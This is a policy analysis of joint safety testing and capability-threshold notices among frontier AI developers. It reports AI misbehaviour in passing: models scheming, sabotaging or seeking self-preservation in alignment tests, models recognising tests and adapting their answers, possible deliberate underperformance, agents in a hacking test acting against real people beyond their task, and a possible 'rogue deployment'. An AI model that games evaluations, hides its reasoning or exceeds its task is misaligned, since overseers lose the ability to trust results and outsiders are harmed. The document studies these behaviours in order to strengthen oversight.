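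Not everyone thinks a new centre is necessary. IT-ISAC, the technology sector's own centre, argued against one in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, though it would gain members and influence if the government agreed. CISA (2025) had already published a playbook for sharing AI security information voluntarily. Others want something larger. Hersman (2026) argued for an AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, and Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, described a report proposing that AI become an official critical infrastructure sector with CISA in the lead.

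That agency has since been missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force, according to Geller's November article, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). The task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards under which developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It adopted no rule, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). One of its subcommittees deals with incident reporting and another with law enforcement. If the same officials both receive developers' incident reports and pursue offenders, that would repeat the arrangement the FAA abandoned in 1976.

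The planned AI-ISAC would serve a different purpose from the clearing body in the specimen clause. The Action Plan describes it as a way to share threat information across critical infrastructure, which mostly means warning banks, hospitals and power companies about attackers. The Frontier Model Forum has channels between developers, but it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Developers who wanted a neutral recipient for reports of their own failures would have to create one or give an existing body that task. They could do so without waiting for the federal government, but they would still need Congress to protect them from outsiders' lawsuits. The Bureaucracy Times notes that experts cited in the Government Accountability Office's November 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity see doubt about liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

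## Testing models under a joint protocol

Unlike incident reporting, joint testing looks for dangers before something has gone wrong. A developer that accepts a duty to test under a joint evaluation protocol must submit each covered model to tests the parties have agreed on, give the tester a specified level of access, and deliver the results to specified recipients by a deadline. A developer fulfills this duty even if its model does badly, so the agreement needs other clauses to set out what happens after a poor result.

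The main argument for joint testing is that a company tends to look for the failures it has already seen in its own models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects joint tests to make results more consistent and to catch dangerous behaviour that a single lab would miss.

### Four ways to divide the work

In mutual testing, each developer tests its rival's models, usually ones already on sale. Under a common test suite, every developer runs the same tests on its own models and sends in the scores and logs. The common suite requires no outside access to the models, but each developer evaluates its own.

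A shared outside evaluator tests every developer's models itself. Governments can fill this role. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state research body, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Embedded evaluators go further by working permanently inside the company, with access like an employee's.

| Form | Access | What stays secret | Who sees the results |
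|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual testing | Released models, with some filters switched off | Model weights, training methods, unreleased models | Both developers, and the public if they agree |
| Common test suite | None for outsiders | Everything except scores and logs | The clearing body, and other developers in summary |
| Shared outside evaluator | Unreleased models, sometimes with their reasoning text, and answers to questions about the company | Weights, and whatever the company redacts | The company first, then the public in edited form |
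| Embedded evaluators | Offices, internal tools, staff, and models in training | Whatever the company redacts | The evaluators and the company in full, the public in part |

Deeper access produces better evidence, but it also teaches the tester more that a competitor would pay to know.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models to keep them from interrupting the tests. OpenAI otherwise used the public interface that any programmer can pay for, so the relaxed safeguards were the main thing it gained from Anthropic's cooperation.

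OpenAI tested whether the Claude models followed their instructions under pressure, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts, or schemed (covertly worked against what their operators wanted). Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that Anthropic's simulated scenarios covered cooperation with misuse, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), sabotage and self-preservation. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's side, mainly concludes that no model was egregiously misaligned.

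| Tester | Area | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a hidden password | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all achieved a perfect score |
| OpenAI | Jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| OpenAI | Factual questions, with limited tools | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less and made more errors |
| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |
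| Anthropic | Alignment overall | o3 did better than Opus 4 on most measures |
| Anthropic | Cooperation with misuse | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help than the Claude models |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. One jailbreak test put 60 forbidden questions to each model in roughly 20 disguises, and a program graded the answers. OpenAI's staff then read a large sample by hand and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained what fair housing law requires, and the program counted this as a failure.

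The choice of questions can also favour one side. In another test, OpenAI reused conversations its testers had written to make OpenAI's own models disobey their instructions. The Claude models beat o3 in this test, as OpenAI had expected, because the attacks targeted other models' weaknesses. OpenAI warned that it knew its own models better than Anthropic's, that the scenarios were deliberately difficult, and that the results did not support sweeping claims. It still found Anthropic's less conventional scenarios useful, including one on whistleblowing, because they covered situations its own tests had not.

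The exercise came too late to affect any release, because every model tested was already on the market. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before the results appeared. There was no public sign of a second round by early December 2026, although OpenAI had described the tests as straightforward to run. A contract could require a new round for each new model, whether or not the companies still wanted to cooperate.

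### One evaluator for four companies

The nearest thing to joint testing since then is a pilot that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, ran in February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what could be made public, and then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to stop.

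Neal & Leroy, a law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says the report is more than 300 pages long. The companies had no right to approve it, and they received a draft one week before publication as a courtesy. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

The companies could leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved the release of their information, so readers of the report cannot know whether another company took part and withdrew. METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

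An enforceable duty would prevent a company from quietly dropping out of joint testing. If the contract named the companies and the dates in advance, a missing report would itself prove a breach. The duty would also let the evaluator publish an unwelcome finding without worrying that the company would refuse the next round.

Tests before a particular release are usually much less extensive. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. METR disclosed all of this, but a rival that relied on such a summary would still depend largely on information from Anthropic.

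### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer host embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for the others. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

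Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and speak directly to employees. Accenture would attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic admitted that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

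Accenture is an awkward choice for an independent check. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly. Anthropic agreed that pooled or government money would be better, but neither source existed. Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators need independence, among other things, and must not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

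That October update announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. The METR team had six members. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

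A November assessment shows how much the right to redact can matter. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of this work came before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews, and that Anthropic provided no payment apart from free use of its models.

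METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep other AI developers from using confidential details to speed up their own work.

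Anthropic's reason is legitimate, and it would apply with more force in a contract with those same developers. The parties could reduce the problem by letting a second neutral expert read the unredacted version and certify that the evidence supports the conclusions. Under a weaker safeguard in METR's agreement, METR may disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether any finding depended on them.

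The evaluators used their freedom to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and the social ties between the two would disqualify a financial auditor. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges wrote before the six evaluators moved in, and METR's later disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against the harshest reading. But the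 point about authority still stands, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic made its commitment alone and can withdraw it alone unless it also makes the promise in a contract.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) confirmed in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The essay proposes making them one of five elements of a federal law, alongside testing and auditing, and presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalise. In the White House accord, other companies made a similar but more general pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

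### What the records can prove

A well-drafted testing clause leaves an arbitrator with simple questions about access, attempts and dates. The harder questions concern quality.

| What the developer promises | Evidence of a breach | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give the tester ten working days of access | Access logs | Whether the tester had the strongest version of the model |
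| Run each task fifty times with listed tools | Transcripts deposited on the day | Whether the instructions to the model were any good |
| Keep the test questions out of training | A gap between scores on old and new questions | Whether the leak was deliberate |
| Deliver the results within five days | The clearing body's receipt | Whether the conclusions are right |

The contract can narrow some of these gaps. A developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of the model file when testing begins and another at release. If the two differ, the developer has changed the model since testing began, and the contract can require a new test.

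The number of attempts has a large effect on what a test finds. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, three attempts have about a 14% chance of revealing the ability and fifty have about a 92% chance. But a careless or reluctant tester can give the model poor instructions in all fifty attempts and record no successes. Drawing out everything a model can do, which researchers call elicitation, takes skill and imagination that no clause can specify.

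The contract could let a neutral team repeat a random selection of tests with the tools available on the original date, and treat a much higher score as indirect evidence of poor effort. The margin has to allow for luck. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and both testers are equally careful, the second score would be at least ten percentage points higher than the first about 9% of the time. With 400 tasks, that would happen only about 0.3% of the time. A small retest would therefore lead to false accusations against too many honest developers.

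Training on the test is even harder to prove. If a model solves 85% of the questions in the common suite but only 60% of new questions of the same difficulty, it has probably seen the old ones. The developer can reply that the questions were online and entered its training data by accident. The contract could require the developer to search its training data for the questions and certify the result, much as the incident clause requires a signed statement each quarter. Testers can also keep questions secret, but only for a while. When OpenAI tests a Claude model through Anthropic's interface, the questions pass through Anthropic's computers, so testers need a steady supply of new ones.

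Since automated graders make mistakes, the developer should deposit the full transcripts as well as the scores. An arbitrator who had only the score for the landlord question would have concluded that the model failed, when it had actually given lawful advice.

### When a model recognises the test

Joint testing assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere, which is becoming harder to defend. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

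A model may behave differently when it suspects a test, and an evaluator cannot rule this out. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of ten when it thinks the situation is real, and never when it suspects a test. In 200 test tasks, an evaluator would expect 20 failures if the model suspected nothing. If it suspects a test in 95% of the tasks, the expected number falls to one, and there is about a 37% chance that the evaluator will see no failures at all. A developer that ran the tests honestly could then show the arbitrator a record with no failures.

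When a model can recognize tests, good results are weaker evidence than bad ones. Misbehavior in a test shows that the model can misbehave, whether or not it recognized the test, but a clean result could come from either a safe model or one that detected the evaluator. Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly. A contract can therefore reasonably impose new duties on a developer after a bad result, but it should not readily waive precautions after a good one.

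Evaluators currently notice much of this suspicion by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Monitoring systems also check this text for misbehaviour, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), but the text may become less informative. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might change, and AISI expected the foundations of that oversight to erode unless developers intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported from the institute's tests of unreleased models that many of the properties that let humans catch an agent's misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. If a model stopped writing down its suspicions, evaluators would lose their simplest way of knowing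 how far to trust a result.

Testers can make their simulations more realistic, since a tool that returns inconsistent data can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Developers can also study models outside tests. AIAIAI.FYI reports that OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. A joint protocol could require each developer to give evaluators a random sample of transcripts from its agents' ordinary internal work. Embedded evaluators are well placed to read it, because they can ask the staff involved what the agent was supposed to be doing and the transcripts can stay on site.

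### What testing costs a developer

Mutual testing of released models gives away little competitive information, because a rival can buy access to them anyway. This is probably part of why OpenAI and Anthropic started with released models. Testing unreleased models gives away far more, because a competitor can learn from a test score what is coming. A neutral evaluator can keep the score from rivals, but its staff may visit one developer in March and another in May, and they will remember what they learned. The contract would need to restrict what they say and, for a time, whom they work for next.

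A developer can avoid most of the delay by having a model tested while finishing other work, but testing can be expensive. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, in building capacity for embedded evaluation. A smaller developer could not match that, so the parties would have to share the cost according to revenue or computing power.

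The tests themselves can do harm. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI stopped its most dangerous cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor tests in real time. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was able to resume most evaluations around the start of October. If a contract had barred every developer from releasing a model until AISI had tested it, the pause could have delayed them all. The parties should therefore name a second evaluator and state who pays if a test harms an outsider.

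### Peer review in nuclear power

The closest precedent for joint testing comes from American nuclear power. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power. The operators at Three Mile Island were never told what had been learned at Davis-Besse, just as the crew of TWA Flight 514 never received the warning about Dulles Airport.

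A presidential commission urged the nuclear power industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team spends around two weeks watching how people run and maintain the reactor. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

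The other companies' chief executives see the grades at a closed annual meeting, but the public does not. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that they own, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. A bad grade therefore costs a careless operator money even if no accident follows.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why the companies accepted this. After Three Mile Island, they realised that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulators against all of them, so each firm's future depended on the worst operator in the industry. The best-run utilities therefore had a selfish reason to pay for inspections, lend their staff and put pressure on a utility that looked competent but whose plant's performance was slipping.

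In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In early 1988, it sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment of its management. The president resigned and the chairman retired early. Rees treats the case as proof of INPO's influence, but also of its dependence on the regulator. INPO's letter carried weight because the plant could not reopen without the regulator's permission.

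American reactors ran better in the decades after 1979. A typical reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the end of the 1990s. The fleet produced about 56% of its maximum possible output in 1980 and 90% in 2002. As with aviation, we can't tell how much of this INPO achieved, because the regulator tightened its rules over the same period and every plant joined INPO at once. Peer review also missed problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The leak had gone on for years, through visits from both INPO and the regulator.

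The comparison with AI is weakest on competition. In 1979, most American utilities were local monopolies, and state regulators set their prices. A Chicago utility could not take customers from one in Philadelphia, so it lost nothing by showing a visitor from Philadelphia how it trained operators or maintained pumps. But an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth a great deal of money.

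From the late 1990s, several states deregulated electricity, and many nuclear reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets. Peer reviews continued. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found no evidence that safety had deteriorated at the plants that changed hands, and some measures improved. This is encouraging, but an AI developer could use a rival's training methods to offer customers a better product. A nuclear plant that learns a rival's maintenance methods may run for a few more days a year, but it still sells the same electricity as other plants.

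Nuclear inspectors examine reactors that change slowly over forty years or more, and they broadly agree on what good practice looks like. A frontier model may be out of date within months, and evaluators still disagree about how to test it. A single grade from 1 to 5 would suggest more certainty than the evidence supports. A developer could still be graded on simpler matters, such as whether it gave evaluators the promised access, preserved its transcripts and corrected the faults they found.

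AI developers could adapt INPO's method by having engineers from rival companies test only released models and neutral staff test unreleased ones. This would remove some of the peer pressure, because engineers who have never seen inside a rival's laboratory cannot tell its chief executive that it is badly run. INPO's closed meeting would be easier to copy. If the neutral evaluators reported each developer's record to the assembled chief executives, a company that had blocked a test would have to explain itself to the others, whose businesses it had put at risk.

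## Giving notice before crossing a capability threshold

Even a thorough joint test does rivals little good if they see the results only after the model is in use. A duty to give threshold notice is meant to warn them sooner. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the voluntary agreement among the Forum's members covers "capabilities of concern", but the agreement sets no deadline for disclosing them.

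Drafters have to decide which event triggers the duty, how long before or after that event the notice is due, who receives it and what it must contain. For example, a developer might promise to notify the clearing body 30 days before starting any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (additions or multiplications). The notice would give the month the run starts and the dangerous abilities the developer will test for.

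These choices affect one another. A developer will tell a neutral body more than a rival, and the earlier it gives notice, the less it can know about the model.

### How developers define their thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the published policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine. Most thresholds describe in words what a model could do or help someone do, and the company runs tests to judge whether a model fits the description. OpenAI has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

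The companies worry about much the same dangers, mainly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but they set different thresholds for them. In December 2025 their thresholds for cyberattacks were as follows.

| Developer | The model crosses the threshold if it can | What an arbitrator would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a general goal | How many systems are "many", and what counts as hardened |
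| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm would probably follow |
| Meta | Break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, quickly or for far less than criminals charge | What criminals charge |
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them | What that person could have done with existing tools |
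| Anthropic | No threshold yet, only a commitment to investigate | Nothing |

A contract requiring each developer to give notice when it crossed its own threshold would therefore produce notices at different times for equally capable models, and Anthropic would not have owed any. It would also reward the developer with the laxest definition. xAI's numerical threshold for biology and chemistry requires the model to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions. This measures how well the model refuses, so a highly capable model that usually refused would never trigger a notice.

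A company can also rewrite its own thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, partly because it had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a level. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if any frontier developer's model crosses a line in a seemingly harmless way, the developer will change the line or find another way to ignore the crossing.

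The parties would need common definitions of the thresholds in an annex that none of them could change alone. They could borrow a rule from the EU code of practice, which requires risk tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Otherwise the annex could soon list only thresholds that every developer had already passed.

### Triggers, from the most provable to the least

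Planned training compute, meaning the number of operations a developer expects to use, is the easiest trigger to prove because there are two independent ways to calculate it. The usual rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). For 600 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens, this gives about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The other method uses the hardware. If 100,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and do useful work 40% of the time, they complete about 1.0 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days. A developer that declared half that amount would have to account for the remaining 15 days of chip use.

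The developer holds the plans, but a cloud provider or chip supplier often holds some of the evidence. A developer that owns its data centres, as Google does, is harder to check. A firm could evade the trigger by splitting one large run into several smaller ones, or by training a modest model on the outputs of a large one. The contract can respond by adding up every stage of training and counting the compute behind any parent model. But nobody can tell from the compute used whether a model will be better at hacking or at translation. If the limit were low, every frontier model would also exceed it, and the clearing body would soon treat the notices as routine.

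The computing cluster's records, which the developer and any cloud provider hold, show exactly when a training run started, so an arbitrator could establish the date quickly. Deciding what counts as a run is harder. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, continued smaller work under stricter controls, and restarted a large run on 28 August while still holding back some experiments. The parties might argue for months over whether such a restart needed a fresh notice. A developer could also call the early weeks of a run an experiment. It would be safer to define a run by the number of chips that a group of related jobs uses over a fixed period.

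A score on an agreed test comes closest to measuring the danger itself. If the developer deposits transcripts, the neutral body also holds the evidence. But the choice of test largely decides whether the trigger fires. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by the technology company noze, notes that the same model scored 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym. A trigger set at 50% would have fired on the first test but not on the other two. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of Irregular's "Hard" challenges and none of its "Elite" ones.

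Chance also affects the result when the test is expensive and each model gets only a few attempts. If the trigger is three successes in ten attempts, a model with a true success rate of 30% would miss it in about 38% of tests. If the trigger were a single success, the model would miss it in only about 3% of tests. The lower trigger also catches more models that are not yet reliable attackers, which seems acceptable when the only consequence is a message.

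The simplest way for a developer to evade the notice duty is not to run the test. Contracts should therefore fix test dates by the calendar or by the amount of training completed. They also need a way to replace tests that have become too easy. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research no longer distinguished between its models, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

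Internal deployment, the day a developer's staff begin using a model for ordinary work, is a trigger that requires less scientific judgement. It also matters for safety, because a model can do damage inside a company long before anyone can buy it. The developer holds all the evidence, which consists of access permissions and usage logs. OpenAI requires GPT-6 Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, which should produce a dated approval. A developer could still evade the trigger by letting a growing group of researchers "test" the model on real projects. The contract could count internal deployment as starting when the model first changes production code, or when people outside the team that built it have used it for a set number of hours.

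### Anthropic's 26% estimate

The share of AI research that AI itself performs is the hardest trigger to prove. It may also matter most, since a developer whose models improve their successors could pull ahead before rivals or regulators had time to react. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a way to calculate this share. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

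IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff had carried out the tasks and how much AI had contributed, and a separate Claude model rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. No category reached full autonomy, but more than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher. The parties could therefore report either 26% or over 90% from the same evidence, depending on which level they chose.

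Suppose a contract required notice when the share of tasks led by Claude reached 25%. If the share were a simple count of tasks, a sample of 15,000 would put it within about 0.7 percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. The ratings could cause a much larger error. If the rating model misjudged one task in ten in each direction and the true share were 20%, it would correctly count 18% of all tasks as led by Claude and wrongly add another 8%. The measured share would then be 26%, which would trigger notice too early.

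Anthropic also trains the rating model, keeps the records and employs the people whose work the model rates. A developer close to the limit could ask engineers to approve each step of a project, which could change the rating from AI having "led" the work to "collaboration" with little change in who did the thinking. A neutral evaluator could reduce this risk by rating a random sample again with a fixed model and fixed instructions. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures.

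Timing would be a problem even with perfect ratings. If the share grew at a steady percentage rate from February to August, it rose from 10% to 26% in under two months. A developer that measured it once a quarter could report a figure comfortably below the threshold and be past it by the next measurement.

Other measures of research automation have been no easier to settle. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated that AI had about doubled the speed of well-defined tasks. Both estimates could be right, because they cover different dates and kinds of work. METR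 acknowledged that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an arbitrator with less access and expertise would struggle to find a breach.

The measure is therefore a poor trigger for a duty that carries a large penalty. It would work better as a figure that every developer reports each quarter by the same method. A sharp rise would lead to an outside review. In November Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors. Lawmakers who adopted them would face the same measurement problem.

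### Why "before" is difficult

A developer chooses when to start a training run, but it has to discover what the finished model can do. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on 7 August 2026. It had seen the relevant test results over the previous few days. It concluded only the night before publication that it could not rule out Critical ability in its upcoming Astra model, so no clause could have required it to report that conclusion a month earlier.

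Abilities can also improve after the first test. The UK's AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. A newer version completed it in six, and also solved an industrial control simulation that no earlier model had solved, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A developer that had reported the first result would have needed to send an update.

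A contract could require each developer to state every quarter how likely it is to cross each threshold within 90 days, choosing from three bands: under 10%, 10% to 50%, and over 50%. A single wrong forecast would not prove that the developer was understating its chances. But suppose it chose the lowest band eight times and crossed the threshold in three of those cases. Even if the true chance had been 10% each time, and the outcomes were independent, three or more crossings would happen only about 4% of the time. Such a record would justify an audit but hardly a fine, since a developer can honestly misjudge several related abilities at once.

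Staged notices would add detail as the developer learned more. The periods below are illustrative.

| Stage | Trigger | Due | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | A run that should exceed the agreed compute | 30 days before it starts | Month of the start, size band, planned tests |
| Forecast | The end of each quarter | Within 10 days | A probability band for each threshold |
| Warning | A lower score on an agreed test, or a written conclusion that staff cannot rule out a crossing | Within 72 hours | The kind of ability and the next test date |
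| Crossing | The full score, or a written conclusion that the model has crossed | Within 24 hours | The test results and the precautions in place |
| Internal use | The planned start of ordinary work by staff with the model | 7 days before | The number of users and the controls on the model |

Only the first and last stages can reliably come before the event, because they depend on the developer's own decisions. Under the "cannot rule out" trigger, a developer doesn't have to be certain before it reports, but managers could discourage staff from writing the conclusion down, as with incident reports. The contract should therefore also require a notice whenever the lower score appears.

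Early warning works best when progress is gradual. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI had time to announce the safeguards it was preparing. In hacking, progress was much more abrupt on at least one test. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest simulated network, but GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. The success rate would have jumped past any intermediate level set as a trigger.

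### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. AISI reported the same month that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation "The Last Ones". Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* describes this as a 32-step attack that takes a human professional about 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

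These averages may give better early warning than the number of completed attacks, which had been zero for every previous model. If the parties had agreed to send a warning at 20 steps and to test regularly during training, Anthropic might have had to send one before Mythos Preview was finished. Its rivals could then have learned before April that one developer was close to a model that could attack a weakly defended network unaided. The warning would not have needed to include the model's name, design or release date.

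OpenAI could have used that warning, because AISI soon found that GPT-5.5 had reached about the same level, scoring 71.4% on expert hacking challenges compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. OpenAI could have tested its own unfinished model on the same simulation and planned restrictions on its release. However, GPT-5.5 completed the full attack in only two of ten attempts, so a trigger set at three successes would have applied to Anthropic's model but not OpenAI's.

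The restricted release gave some defenders time to prepare, and was probably more useful to them than a message to rivals. But Anthropic did this voluntarily and chose the timing itself.

### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI gave a nearly complete threshold notice without any contract. Its announcement of 7 August named the kind of ability, the unreleased model, Astra, and the level it might have reached, but gave no scores. It also listed OpenAI's precautions, which included stricter security and a pause on internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and published some of the evidence, including attacks that used previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. Rivals therefore had 25 days' warning of the firm conclusion, although the ability already existed when OpenAI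 gave the first notice.

From an earlier plan notice, the clearing body could have learned that a large run was coming, but probably not that the model would stand out at hacking. Warnings triggered at lower scores might have helped if OpenAI had tested unfinished versions often enough. OpenAI also had an unusual reason to be open in August, because it had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face less than three weeks before.

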